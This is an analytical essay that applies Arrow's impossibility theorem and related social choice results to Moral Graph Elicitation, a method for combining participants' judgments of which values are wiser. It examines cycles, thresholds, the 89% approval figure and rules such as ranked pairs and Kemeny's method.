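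Suppose that one winning coalition accepts a → b, another accepts b → c, and only the people who belong to both accept a → c. The collective graph contains the first two edges, so it must also contain the third, which means that the people in the overlap are a winning coalition by themselves. A similar argument shows that adding people to a winning coalition never stops it from winning. Taking overlaps with further coalitions leaves a core of people, the oligarchs, who belong to every winning coalition and can win on their own. The core can't be empty, since no edge appears without a supporter.

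This also explains why majority voting can't guarantee a transitive result. With three participants, any two form a winning coalition. Each participant is left out of the coalition formed by the other two, so no one belongs to every winning coalition and the core is empty.

Completeness reduces the core to one person. Suppose one member of the core accepts a → b and everyone else accepts b → a. Completeness requires one of these edges to appear. It can't be b → a, because an edge needs the support of everyone in the core. So a → b appears with a single supporter, who must therefore be the entire core.

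For a moral graph, this means that raising the threshold won't guarantee transitivity unless it reaches 100%. Suppose an edge needs 12 votes out of 15. If 12 people accept the move from a to b and 12 accept the move from b to c, as few as nine may accept both. The move from a to c can then fall three votes short, even though every participant's own judgments are transitive. If the rule must also treat all participants alike, the oligarchy has to include everyone, which leaves only unanimity.

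### A veto for everyone

Suppose three participants judge the moves between discipline, curiosity and a healthy family environment as follows:

| Move | First participant | Second participant | Third participant | By majority | By unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discipline → curiosity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Accepted | Accepted |
| Curiosity → family environment | Yes | Yes | No | Accepted | Rejected |
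| Discipline → family environment | Yes | Yes | No | Accepted | Rejected |

The unanimity rule always keeps the graph transitive. If all three participants accept both steps of a chain, each of them accepts the whole move, so that move is unanimous too. But the third participant alone has kept family environment out of the ranking. If this person then decides that discipline is about keeping one's word, and that moving to curiosity only changes the subject, the last edge disappears and the graph is empty. The other two together can't restore any of the edges.

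In a large group, this makes unanimity useless. If each person independently has a 99% chance of accepting a move, the chance that 500 people all accept it is less than 1%. A few careless answers would remove nearly every edge.

Requiring unanimity guarantees that there are no cycles only if the same people vote on every edge, and in the trial different people voted on different edges. Fifteen people could all accept the move from discipline to curiosity, a second group could all accept the move from curiosity to family environment, and a third could all accept the move from family environment back to discipline. These three unanimous edges would form a cycle, though nobody had contradicted themselves.

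Reading a missing edge as a tie doesn't avoid the oligarchy either. Curiosity would then tie with family environment, and family environment with discipline, while curiosity still ranked above discipline. The strict comparisons in such a relation are transitive but the ties aren't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a theorem about complete relations of this kind, which the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1969. A rule that produces them for every profile of rankings and meets the Pareto condition and independence must be an oligarchy. The oligarchs can together put one option above another, and each can stop the group from ranking an option above one that he or she strictly prefers to it.

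One could instead read a missing edge as no comparison. John Weymark covered this case in *Arrow's Theorem with Social Quasi-Orderings* (1984) and also found oligarchies. His result uses Arrow's version of independence, which allows an edge to depend on how people compare the two options in both directions. Endriss and Grandi's stricter version allows it to depend only on who accepts that edge. This matters for MGE because the October tests discard an edge when too many people favour the opposite direction. Weymark's theorem also applies to rules like that.

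### When the graph has to produce a winner

An oligarchy with two or more members can also produce an empty collective graph, because two oligarchs who hold opposite views on every pair of values have no edge in common. The third property in the table above is that the collective graph contains at least one edge whenever every individual graph does. Only dictatorships satisfy this seemingly modest requirement, because a dictatorship is an oligarchy with one member, so there is no second member to disagree.

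Other reasonable requirements also lead to dictatorship. Jon Doyle and Michael Wellman proved in 1991 that this happens if the group must rank, in either direction, any two options that at least one member ranks. MGE doesn't meet this requirement, since it leaves out conflicts it can't resolve. Pini and co-authors (2009) studied partial orders that have either a top option, at least as good as all the others, or a bottom one, at least as bad as all the others. If the collective order must always be of this kind, the procedure must be a dictatorship. Endriss and Grandi point out that both results follow from their theorem, and that the focus on top and bottom options is somewhat arbitrary, since any disjunctive property would have the same effect.

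Pini's result is awkward for anyone who wants to train a model on a partial order. The developer needs a winning value for each context, naturally defined as one at least as wise as all the others. A procedure can avoid having a dictator if its ranking may be incomplete, but not if the ranking must also have a winner in this sense.

Under a weaker definition, a developer could accept any value that no other value beats, even if it isn't comparable with everything else. Such a value always exists if the graph has no cycles, even if the graph isn't transitive, because a path that follows the edges from one value to the next must eventually stop at a value with no outgoing edge. If several values qualify, the developer would have to choose among them or let the model use any of them.

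Endriss and Grandi's theorem doesn't apply here, since being free of cycles is not a contagious, implicative or disjunctive property. But they report that Tohmé and co-authors (2008), who studied how to merge graphs of arguments, argued that very few rules are suitable. Oligarchies work, and so do rules that let each of certain people block any edge, even if those people can't force one through together. The economists Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein had found a similar restriction for preferences in *General Possibility Theorems for Group Decisions* (1972). With at least four people and three options, a rule must give somebody a veto if it never produces cycles, meets the Pareto condition and independence, and is positively responsive. Positive responsiveness means that one person's change of mind is enough to break a tie between two options.

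Supermajority rules aren't positively responsive, which allows them to prevent cycles in a large group without giving anyone a veto. Suppose 500 people vote on every move between the trial's 85 values, and an edge needs 495 votes. If nobody's own judgments contain a cycle, each person must reject at least one edge of any given cycle, making at least 500 rejections in total. An accepted edge has at most five rejections, so a cycle would need at least 100 edges, which is more than 85 values can form. Nobody has a veto, because it takes six people to block an edge.

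This rule is fair to all participants and never produces cycles, but it would be hardly more useful than unanimity. A move that 98% of people accept would still fail. The graph would probably have few edges, and many values would go unbeaten only for that reason. The rule would also require each person to answer 7,140 questions, compared with three in the trial.

### Whether the theorem is only about preferences

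A defender of the moral graph might reply that Arrow's theorem is irrelevant because Arrow wrote about preferences over outcomes, such as candidates or policies. A moral graph contains no outcomes, and nobody asks participants what they want. Klingefjord and colleagues invite this reply when they describe the normal inputs to social choice as a population's stated or revealed preferences and distinguish their own data from them.

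But the proof above uses only who accepts which edge and what transitivity requires. It assumes nothing about preferences or outcomes, so it works equally well if an edge means "is wiser than". Philosophers have already applied the theorem to the choice between scientific theories, where the "voters" are criteria such as simplicity and accuracy, and to combining different kinds of evidence. Endriss and Grandi use their version to show that a rule for combining several ways of sorting data into clusters must be an oligarchy if it treats each pair of data points independently. An edge there means that two data points belong in the same cluster, which is not a preference.

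A better objection would be that one of the theorem's conditions is unreasonable for judgments of wisdom in particular. Independence is the obvious candidate, for the reasons given earlier. Research on merging the beliefs of several agents offers a precedent. Maynard-Zhang and Lehmann (2003) avoided Arrow's theorem by replacing completeness with a less demanding condition and weakening independence, and they stressed the importance of both changes. Endriss and Grandi showed that replacing completeness had no effect on the impossibility, because the new condition, like completeness, is disjunctive. The 2003 result therefore depends entirely on the weaker form of independence.

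The other candidate is transitivity, which Klingefjord and colleagues assume for judgments of wisdom. Perhaps someone can think curiosity wiser than discipline, and a third value wiser than curiosity, without thinking the third value wiser than discipline. If so, there would be no reason to expect a transitive graph, and theorems about rules that preserve transitivity wouldn't matter much. But a defender of MGE can't easily reject transitivity, because without it votes on different pairs of values can't be chained together, and the main reason for ranking the values with PageRank disappears.

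## Whether richer information or agreement avoids the impossibility

Arrow's theorem covers rules that receive only people's rankings of the options, so giving a rule more information is one possible way around it. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest this in the first appendix to their 2024 paper. In their view, social choice theory can overcome its impasses by using data on the values behind people's preferences, on how those values relate to each other, and on how they relate to contexts. They say that exploring the idea fully is beyond the paper's scope.

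The appendix quotes the economist Amartya Sen in support. Sen says that Arrow's theorem, and the "discussion and scrutiny" that followed it, have taught us to broaden the "informational base" of social choice. The appendix cites his 1970 book, *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*, but the passage reads as if he wrote it much later. It may come from *The Informational Basis of Social Choice* (2011), or from the chapters he added to the expanded edition of the 1970 book (2017). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the information Sen proposed adding was measures of welfare that allow comparisons between people, or information about what people are able to do with their lives.

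Edelman and colleagues returned to the subject in 2025. Suppose one group ranks free speech above content moderation because it thinks free speech helps people find the truth, and another ranks moderation higher because it puts dignity and safety first. A procedure that uses only the two rankings can't distinguish this disagreement from a difference in taste. That is a good reason to collect richer data, but whether a rule could then meet Arrow's conditions depends on how the rule uses that data.

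### What welfare comparisons add

In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) gives the example of three people dividing a cake. If each wants as much as possible, a majority will always favour taking some from one person and sharing it between the other two, even if that person already has the least. Majority voting can't take into account who is badly off, because rankings don't contain that information.

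Sen proved in 1970 that measuring how strongly each person feels isn't enough by itself to avoid the impossibility. Suppose participants score each value by how much it would matter to them if the model followed it, and each person chooses their own zero and unit. Changing the zero and unit can turn any two scores into any other two in the same order, so scores of 9 and 3 carry the same information as 1 and 0, or 500 and 499. Independence requires a rule to compare two options using only people's scores for those two, so the rule can use only which option each person scores higher. Rankings already contain that information, so Arrow's theorem applies again.

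Scores on a common scale are different. The next table takes the three groups from Condorcet's example, whose rankings form a cycle, and gives them scores:

| Group | Discipline | Curiosity | Family environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Second third | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Final third | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 14 | 22 | 15 |

Curiosity has the highest total. It also has the highest minimum score, 3, because each of the other values gets a 0 from at least one group. Ranking by total and ranking by minimum score both always produce a ranking, have no dictator, and compare two values using only the scores for those two. But both rules depend entirely on the common scale. If the final third's scores should be three times as large, family environment has the highest total, with 35 against 28 for curiosity.

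Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, argues that even when we can compare both levels and differences of welfare, the available rules must ignore a range of questions about distribution. He also examines why it is hard to combine welfare with other kinds of information in a single rule. This problem is more relevant to the moral graph, because most of the graph's additional information has nothing to do with welfare.

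### What the ranking does with the extra data

A moral graph contains no welfare scores. A yes vote means that somebody in a story became wiser, but it doesn't show how much wiser, or how much the voter would mind if the model followed another value. The developers could add a survey question about how much voters would mind, but the answers would show whose interests are most at stake, not which value is wiser. A person might care deeply about a value that they would give up after a little more experience.

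MGE collects a lot of other information, including the interview, the text of the cards, the context, and the reasons given in each story, but most of it has no effect on the ranking. PageRank uses only the arrows, so replacing every card with a letter and deleting the stories after the vote would leave the scores unchanged. Sen writes that procedures differ largely in the information they use and the information they have to ignore. By that standard, MGE gathers rich information but counts the votes in a fairly ordinary way. The reasons may well lead participants to vote more thoughtfully, but Arrow's theorem makes no assumption about how thoughtfully people formed their judgments.

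The ranking does keep context, because every edge belongs to a specific context. But the same problem remains within any context that has three or more values.

The ranking does use one kind of additional information, which is how people voted on other pairs of values. Fleurbaey, in *On the informational basis of social choice*, notes a consensus that escaping Arrow's result requires comparisons of well-being, and proposes a broader idea of information that can include people's preferences about options outside the pair being compared. PageRank uses broader information in this sense, but so does the Borda count, which needs no interviews or cards. This only means that both rules drop independence.

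A different ranking rule could use the reasons in the stories. For each story, GPT-4 names a good that the two values share. For discipline and curiosity, it named achievement and personal growth. Suppose a second story describes a move from curiosity to shared projects, and the shared good is closeness between parent and child. Someone could accept both moves and still need discipline, because nothing in the second story suggests that shared projects help a child achieve anything. The two votes therefore give little support to the move from discipline to shared projects, though they would give much more if both stories were about achievement. A rule could count votes along a chain only when every step concerns the same good. This rule would still violate independence, but it would provide a principle for deciding which other votes are relevant, and it would use information that rankings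 don't contain. It would be a fair test of the claim in the appendix, though nobody seems to have tried it.

### Rankings of rankings

Another of Sen's ideas, meta-rankings, looks closer to a moral graph. In the 1970s he suggested that people also rank the preference rankings they could have. A smoker may prefer smoking to abstaining and still think it would be better to have the opposite preference. Wisdom judgments are similar because values shape what people prefer, and participants judge which value it is better to choose by.

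Meta-rankings describe one person more fully, but a group still has to combine them. Three values can be ranked in six ways. If every participant ranks those six rankings from best to worst, the group has six options instead of three, and Arrow's theorem still applies. Separately, Edelman and colleagues object that deciding which preferences about preferences should count requires normative judgments beyond the preferences themselves.

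The economist John Harsanyi proposed using extended preferences to compare welfare between people. An extended preference is a preference between being one person, with that person's situation and tastes, and being another. For example, someone might rather be a strict parent with an obedient child than an easygoing parent with a bored one. Harsanyi thought that people who fully understood what causes differences in taste would come to agree on these comparisons. The agreed comparisons would then provide the common scale needed for the earlier table.

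The reader of a transition story also imagines choosing by two different values, but compares two stages in one fictional person's life and judges which is wiser, rather than which is better to live. Even a complete set of these judgments wouldn't show whether one participant's loss is greater than another's gain.

Harsanyi's proposal depends on people agreeing, and Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, examines how much agreement matters when the preferences are moral. He starts from theories in which moral facts consist of what a group of ideal advisors would prefer. These advisors are well informed, rational and impartial, so they are better placed to judge wisdom than participants recruited through Prolific. If they must all have the same ranking, combining their views is easy. Adler shows that if they can disagree in any way about three or more options, only a unanimity rule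 treats all advisors alike and satisfies independence and two versions of the Pareto condition. Majority voting becomes possible if some patterns of disagreement can't occur, but he finds that adding two further conditions again leads to the unanimity rule.

Making people wiser and better informed doesn't avoid Arrow's impossibility unless it also changes how they disagree. Klingefjord and colleagues believe it does, arguing that most conflicts between values are illusory because one side is defending a slogan or has a different context in mind. This is a claim about which profiles will occur, so it concerns the condition of universal domain.

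### How much agreement majority voting needs

Majority voting can rank options without cycles even when people disagree. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that it does so when preferences are single-peaked. This means that the options fit on a line, and each person has a favourite and likes the options on each side of it less the further away they are. With an odd number of voters, the majority's ranking is then transitive, and the median voter's favourite comes first.

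Suppose parents place the three values on a line according to how firmly a parent directs the child, with discipline at one end, curiosity at the other and family environment in the middle. Strict parents rank discipline first and curiosity last, permissive parents do the opposite, and moderate parents rank family environment first. These parents disagree sharply, but none of them ranks family environment last. In Condorcet's example, each value comes last for a third of the voters, so any value placed in the middle would be some voters' last choice.

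Sen generalised this in 1966 with a condition called value restriction. In every set of three options, there must be one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last. The options don't have to fit on a single line, and people can agree about different things in different sets. With an odd number of voters, majority voting again gives a transitive ranking.

Balancing values would help meet this condition. If people who favour discipline and people who favour curiosity all judge a third value wiser than their own, everyone ranks it first of the three. More generally, if a majority judges one value wiser than each of the others in its context, a developer can train on that value and ignore any cycles among the others. This is the most promising form of the argument from agreement, because a developer needs a winning value more than a complete ranking.

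But a value that settles one dispute doesn't necessarily settle the others. A context could have three balancing values, each accepted by the two sides it was meant to reconcile, and those three could still form a cycle. We can't tell from the trial how often this happens, because its 85 values make 98,770 sets of three and each participant judged only three moves. Even if each participant's three moves had all been among the same three values, 500 people could have covered at most 500 of those sets.

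Black's and Sen's theorems also assume that each person ranks all the options, but MGE participants may reject a move because they see the two values as separate goods. Majorities can then accept both steps of a chain and reject the direct move from the first value to the last, even without circular judgments, as in the earlier example about exploring options and critical thinking.

### Whether deliberation produces it

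The political theorists John Dryzek and Christian List proposed in *Social Choice Theory and Deliberative Democracy* (2003) that discussion can make preferences more single-peaked. People first identify a common issue, then agree on where the options lie with respect to it, and then each decide which position they prefer. Dryzek and List call this meta-agreement. For example, two parents can agree that the issue is how firmly to direct a child and still want opposite things.

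List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean tested the idea in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), using data from Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of citizens read balanced briefing material, discuss an issue in moderated groups, and question experts. They measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fit a single line, before and after deliberation. The share tended to rise, especially on issues that had received little public attention and among people who seemed to have deliberated well. Agreement about the options themselves didn't generally increase, so the share didn't rise simply because people agreed more.

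This measure needs careful reading. With three options it can't fall below two thirds, because at least one option must come last for no more than a third of the people, and everyone else fits the line that has this option in the middle. A high share doesn't rule out a cycle either. Consider 100 people:

| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | Discipline | Family environment | Curiosity |
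| 49 | Family environment | Curiosity | Discipline |
| 2 | Curiosity | Discipline | Family environment |

The first two groups fit a line with family environment in the middle, so the share is 98%. Yet the majorities still form a cycle, because 51 people put discipline above family environment, 98 put family environment above curiosity, and 51 put curiosity above discipline. The other two people are enough to create the cycle because two of the contests are so close. Such cases should be uncommon, but a high share only makes cycles less likely and doesn't rule them out.

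Later work has questioned the theory behind these results. Valeria Ottonelli and Daniele Porello argued in 2013 that meta-agreement is much more demanding than it sounds and leaves little room for pluralism, because people must share a way of understanding the issue as well as a list of options. Soroush Rafiee Rad and Olivier Roy simulated deliberation in 2021 and found that when people are strongly biased towards their own opinions, it tends to create incoherent group preferences rather than remove them.

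It is also doubtful whether MGE counts as deliberation. Klingefjord and colleagues say their stories borrow from deliberative democracy, since participants see the moral reasoning for a move before they vote. Afterwards, 70.3% of participants agreed that they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% said they had gained respect for the others. But they never talked to each other. Nobody measured their rankings before and after, so the trial provides no evidence that those rankings moved towards single-peakedness. The researchers could easily fix this by asking people to rank the four or five most popular values in a context, once before they read any stories and once at the end.

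### Treating wisdom as something people can get right

If some answers are correct, disagreement can come from voters' mistakes. Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that one of two answers is correct, that each voter has the same chance of choosing it, above 50% whichever answer it is, and that voters' errors are independent given the correct answer. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 15 is right 79% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. If each voter is right less than half the time, the majority is more likely to be wrong as the group grows.

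There may be no single fact about whether a new value is wiser, because that depends on whether a particular person still needs the old one, which could differ from one parent to another. But the definition makes a prediction that researchers could check. They could find people who have adopted curiosity as a value and ask them some months later whether they still rely on discipline. Researchers could then measure how often participants' judgments are right without needing a final theory of morality.

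The competence condition also needs care because people could be good at recognising real gains but bad at rejecting false ones. Suppose readers say yes to 80% of real gains and, because the stories are persuasive, to 60% of moves that aren't gains, so they judge only 40% of those moves correctly. A majority vote among 101 readers would accept almost every real gain, but also about 98% of the false ones. With enough votes, requiring 70% support would separate the two. To choose the threshold, the researchers would need to know both rates, which they could estimate by including some stories about moves that are clearly not improvements.

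Independence is harder to defend, since everyone voting on an edge reads a story from the same generator, and often the same story. In *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (2004), Franz Dietrich and Christian List proved that when jurors share one body of evidence, as a jury grows, its chance of being right approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading. If one story in five misleads most of its readers, the majority will be wrong about roughly one move in five, however many people vote. Using several stories about the same move could help, especially if different people or models wrote them.

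If the assumptions did hold, there would be a correct ranking, and a cycle would mean that at least one majority had made a mistake. The economist Peyton Young showed in 1988 that the ranking most likely to be correct is the one that agrees with the most individual votes on pairs, provided every vote has the same chance of being right and that chance is above one half. John Kemeny had proposed the same rule in 1959 for other reasons.

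For example, suppose 15 people judge each pair of values and say directly which is wiser. Curiosity beats discipline by 12 to 3, family environment beats curiosity by 10 to 5, and discipline beats family environment by 9 to 6. The six possible rankings agree with the votes as follows:

| Ranking, wisest first | Votes in agreement, out of 45 |
|---|---|
| Family environment, curiosity, discipline | 28 |
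| Curiosity, discipline, family environment | 26 |
| Curiosity, family environment, discipline | 23 |
| Discipline, family environment, curiosity | 22 |
| Family environment, discipline, curiosity | 19 |
| Discipline, curiosity, family environment | 17 |

The first ranking goes against the narrowest majority, 9 to 6. If each vote is 60% likely to be right and all six rankings were equally plausible beforehand, the first is 2.25 times as likely as the second. Family environment then has a 60% chance of being the wisest value, compared with 34% for curiosity.

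Young's rule doesn't refute Arrow's theorem, because it violates independence. But it is based on an account of how voters make mistakes, which justifies the violation and determines exactly how votes on other pairs should count. PageRank has no comparable basis. Young's rule can also be used to work out how confident we should be in the winner. However, it assumes that there is a complete correct ranking, which is a weakness for moral graphs because, like PageRank, it ranks even values that are separate goods.

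### What 89% of participants agreed to

The best-known figure from the trial is that 89% of participants approved of the result. This may be weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because Klingefjord and colleagues describe what those people approved of in different ways. According to the abstract, participants thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value hadn't come out as the wisest. In a post on X quoted by DailyAI, Edelman said they agreed that the winning values were fair.

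The section on legitimacy gives the fullest description of this result. Participants saw their card between a wiser and a less wise neighbour, and 89% called its position fair. An appendix on ideological rhetoric refers back to this result but describes it differently. In that version, people whose value was "less wise" endorsed the winning value ahead of their own in 89% of cases.

These findings are different, since a losing candidate can call an election fair without thinking that the winner was the better candidate. If participants were judging fairness, the figure shows that they accepted the procedure and where it placed them, which matters for legitimacy but not for Arrow's theorem. If they endorsed the winner above their own value, the figure would be evidence about how they rank values. It would also suggest that the winner has broad support even among people who started with other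 values, which is the kind of agreement a developer needs most. The detailed description supports the fairness reading. The two readings could coincide for someone whose wiser neighbour was also the winning value, but a neighbour is only one edge away, and the winner may be further.

This result is also why Klingefjord and colleagues think that transitivity holds for at least one step. A participant who accepts that a neighbouring value is wiser than their own has accepted one edge that other people voted for. That is useful evidence that people can endorse each other's judgments, but transitivity is about combining steps. The result doesn't show whether participants who judge value B wiser than A, and C wiser than B, will also judge C wiser than A.

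The researchers came close to testing transitivity. Each participant saw three cards in a chain: the less wise neighbour, their own value, and the wiser neighbour. The researchers could have asked participants who accepted both steps whether the third value was wiser than the first. The version in the appendix would also test transitivity if some of the winning values were several edges away, because each person would then judge a whole chain at once.

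A cycle can occur even with 89% agreement on every edge. Suppose nine equal groups of people rank nine values. The first group ranks them in order from 1 to 9, and each later group moves the previous group's top value to the bottom. Eight of the nine groups then rank value 1 above value 2, eight rank 2 above 3, and so on, up to the eight that rank 9 above 1. Each edge in this cycle has the support of eight ninths of the people, or about 89%, though every person's own ranking is consistent.

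It is also hard to know how much approval to expect from people who have just finished a pleasant interview about their values. The researchers ran two control studies, with 300 people each, on Pol.is, where participants submit statements and vote on them. They compared answers to other survey questions, but only MGE participants were asked whether their value's position was fair. The researchers could show some participants their card with its two neighbours swapped, so that the value others judged less wise appears as the wiser one. If most of them still called the position fair, the 89% approval would be weak evidence for the graph.

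## How cycles arise and what can be done with them

When the values in a context form a cycle, each of them has an arrow leading to another that people judged wiser, so a developer has no unbeaten value to train on. A cycle can arise because people whose own judgments are consistent disagree with each other, because different people voted on different edges, or because "wiser" isn't a transitive relation. A remedy that suits a cycle with one of these causes can be wrong for a cycle with another.

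### Consistent people who disagree

Suppose 100 people rank three values by wisdom in a single context:

| People | Wisest | Second | Least wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 35 | B | C | A |
| 25 | C | A | B |

If people endorse an upgrade whenever they rank its target higher, then 65 people judge A wiser than B, 75 judge B wiser than C, and 60 judge C wiser than A. All three edges have majority support and form a cycle, though nobody holds a circular view or has made a mistake.

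The assumption is a strong one, because by the definition of "wiser", people who rank C above A should accept the move from A to C only if choosing by C means they no longer need A. If ten of the 60 see the move as a shift in focus and vote no, the edge loses its majority and the cycle disappears. Judgments of wisdom might therefore produce fewer cycles than preferences do, but only because they produce fewer edges.

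How often cycles arise depends on how people's views are distributed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if every possible profile is equally likely, cycles become more frequent as the numbers of people and options grow. With three options and a very large group, the probability of a cycle is about 9%. But real opinions are hardly ever spread so evenly, and even small systematic departures from that assumption can make cycles much rarer.

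### Different voters on different edges

A cycle can also appear in the results when the population as a whole has none. Suppose 60% of a large population ranks A over B over C, and the other 40% ranks them in reverse order. If the same 15 people compare all three pairs, they can't produce a cycle, because one of the two rankings has a majority among them. But if a separate random group of 15 compares each pair, the three results form a cycle about one time in six. With groups of 101, they do so only about 2% of the time.

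More votes would remove a cycle of this kind if the voters were chosen at random. In the trial they were not, so each edge in a cycle could have had its own group of voters inclined to accept it. In that case, adding voters chosen the same way would only confirm the cycle.

### Whether "wiser" is transitive

The definition used by Klingefjord and colleagues seems to make "wiser" transitive, as the earlier chain from listing viewpoints to critical thinking illustrated. On this reading, a cycle means that any one of its values can replace all the others, which isn't a contradiction. The cards are therefore close to duplicates, and the developers should probably merge them.

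But the definition gives two reasons why an old value might become unnecessary, and the reason can change along a chain. Someone might value candour when advising a friend in distress. In one story, they move to tactful honesty, which balances candour with kindness. In a second, they decide that the point of tact was to leave the friend calmer, so they move to giving comfort. In a third, they decide that people are most comforted by having someone they can trust, and that trust comes from plain speaking, so they return to candour.

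Each story describes a recognisable gain, and a sensible reader could accept all three. A strict reader would reject the second, because tactful honesty combines two goods and the story about comfort clarifies only one of them. A person who chooses by comfort may still need candour. The prompts ask GPT-4 to name one meaningful thing that both values share, which makes it easy to overlook a good that the new value has dropped.

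The philosopher Larry Temkin argues in *Rethinking the Good* (2012) that "better than, all things considered" may not be transitive, because the factors that matter in comparing two options can depend on which two they are. The example about candour has this pattern. If Temkin is right, and if his argument carries over to wisdom, some cycles are accurate, and a rule that breaks them overrides a correct comparison. Many philosophers disagree, including John Broome, who holds that transitivity is part of what words like "better" mean.

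Ruth Chang defends a less radical idea, parity, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002). She argues that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they aren't exactly equal. One sign of parity is that slightly improving one option doesn't make it better than the other. Parity doesn't create cycles by itself, but it could make them easy to produce, since a story might lead readers to prefer whichever of two values on a par it presents as the discovery.

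A small follow-up study could help tell these causes apart. A cycle of three values has three edges, and each participant in the trial answered three questions, so each member of a new random group could judge the whole cycle without extra work. If the cycle disappears, it probably came from who voted on each edge. If it remains although hardly anyone accepts all three moves, it comes from real disagreement between people. If many individuals accept all three, the relation isn't transitive as they understand it, or the stories are too persuasive.

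### How high the threshold would have to be

The developers could also try to prevent cycles by requiring more than a simple majority for each edge. If every participant judges every edge, and nobody's own judgments contain a cycle, a threshold above (k − 1)/k rules out cycles of k values.

To see why, suppose there are n people and k edges that would form a cycle. Each person must reject at least one of these edges, because accepting all of them would be circular, so there are at least n rejections in total. But if more than (k − 1)/k of the people support every edge, each edge has fewer than n/k rejections, and all k edges together have fewer than n. These totals contradict each other, so at least one edge must lack that level of support.

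The 495-vote rule for the trial's 85 values relied on the same counting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more general version, which Franz Dietrich and Christian List proved in 2007. It covers judgments on any linked propositions, where k is the size of the largest set of propositions that is inconsistent but becomes consistent if any one of them is removed.

The following table shows what the result requires when the same 15 people vote on every edge:

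| Values in the cycle | Support each edge must exceed | Votes needed out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 8 |
| 3 | 66.7% | 11 |
| 4 | 75% | 12 |
| 5 | 80% | 13 |
| 85 | 98.8% | 15 |

Ruling out three-value cycles therefore requires each edge to have more than two thirds support. Exactly two thirds isn't enough, because every edge of the cycle in Condorcet's example, with three groups of equal size, has that much support.

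In the profile of 100 people, a two-thirds rule removes both C over A, which has 60 votes, and A over B, which has 65. Only B over C remains, so A and B are both unbeaten and the graph doesn't rank them against each other. A threshold of 61 votes would have broken the cycle and kept both of the stronger edges, but nobody could have known that number in advance. None of these thresholds is guaranteed to prevent cycles when different people vote on different edges.

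### One small cycle in 100 edges

Klingefjord and colleagues ignored the edges of the one small cycle. They also left out unresolved conflicts about 4% of the time, though they don't say what the 4% is a share of. They conclude that a representative sample of Americans was able to build a coherent graph.

The evidence for this is weak, because the graph had few places where a cycle could appear. Its 100 edges cover at most 2.8% of the 3,570 pairs of values. A cycle of three values needs an edge between every pair of them, and if the edges were placed at random, only about two of the 98,770 possible sets of three would have all three edges. If the direction of each edge were then decided by a coin toss, the graph would contain, on average, about one cycle of three or four values, plus some longer ones.

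The software grouped similar values together, so the real edges were not scattered at random, and this clustering makes more cycles possible. If the values were split evenly between the three scenarios and no edges crossed between scenarios, six or seven sets of three values would have edges between every pair. Choosing each edge's direction by coin toss would then turn one or two of those sets into cycles. The trial had one cycle, which is probably better than chance, but not obviously by much.

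The voters may not be the reason cycles are rare either. GPT-4 wrote stories only for moves it judged plausible. If its judgments about which values are wiser are fairly consistent, the moves it proposes will rarely form a loop, whatever participants think of them. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute's October 2023 report, the procedure also doesn't create edges that would form loops, which would itself keep cycles rare. The 4% figure has a similar weakness, since a conflict can be left out only if the software put the question to a vote.

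A useful baseline would be the number of cycles among all the moves that participants judged, regardless of how they voted. If there were almost none, participants had little opportunity to create cycles, and the graph's coherence comes from GPT-4. Researchers could also keep the graph's existing pairs, randomize their directions thousands of times, and see how often the result has as few cycles as the real graph.

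A better test would cover fewer values more thoroughly. Ten values in one context have 90 possible moves between them, so 15 votes on each move would take 1,350 votes, fewer than the 1,500 that the trial's participants could have cast. If each pair had one edge in a random direction, about 30 of the 120 sets of three values would form cycles. Finding only one or two cycles would be evidence that people agree.

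### What to do with a cycle

For the profile of 100 people, the possible remedies give different answers:

| Remedy | Resulting order | Value to train on |
|---|---|---|
| Delete every edge in the cycle | None | No recommendation |
| Treat the three values as tied | A, B and C level | Any of the three |
| Drop the weakest edge | A, then B, then C | A |
| Train personalised models | Each group keeps its own | A for 40 people, B for 35, C for 25 |
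| Vote for a favourite | A, then B, then C | A |

Deleting the whole cycle, as Klingefjord and colleagues did, is cautious, but it discards edges that weren't the problem, including B's 75-vote majority over C. Deletion can also override unanimous judgments. Suppose three people rank four values as W, X, Y, Z; Y, Z, W, X; and Z, W, X, Y. All three judge W wiser than X, but each of the six majority edges belongs to some cycle, so deleting cyclic edges leaves the graph empty. MGE then fails the Pareto condition, even with complete votes and consistent voters.

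Treating the members of a cycle as tied keeps more of the graph. Any value with an edge into the cycle still ranks below all its members, and any value that the cycle leads to still ranks above them. This is sensible if the values are near-duplicates, or if Chang is right and they are on a par, since a model could then reasonably use any of them. But it handles the four-value example no better, because all four values would tie and the model could choose by X when everyone thinks W is wiser.

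The policy in the October report is not to create an edge that would close a loop. This keeps as many edges as possible but makes the result depend on the order in which the software considers them. If C over A comes last, that edge is left out and A wins. If A over B comes last, B wins, and if B over C comes last, C wins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same weakness in rules that settle propositions one after another, and notes that it leaves them open to agenda manipulation.

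Ranked pairs, which the economist Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987, avoids this by starting with the largest majority. It accepts B over C with 75 votes, then A over B with 65, and skips C over A because that edge would complete a cycle. The final ranking is A, B, C.

Markus Schulze's method instead compares chains of edges, where a chain is only as strong as its weakest edge. A beats B directly with 65 votes. B can reach A only through C, and that chain has a strength of 60, the majority for C over A. A reaches C through B with a strength of 65, while C reaches A with only 60. A therefore ranks ahead of both B and C.

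Kemeny's rule, which chooses the ranking that agrees with the most individual votes, gives the same winner. The ranking A, B, C agrees with 180 of the 300 votes, and the next best, B, C, A, agrees with 170. In a cycle of three values with no ties, all three methods amount to dropping the weakest edge, but they can give different results for larger cycles.

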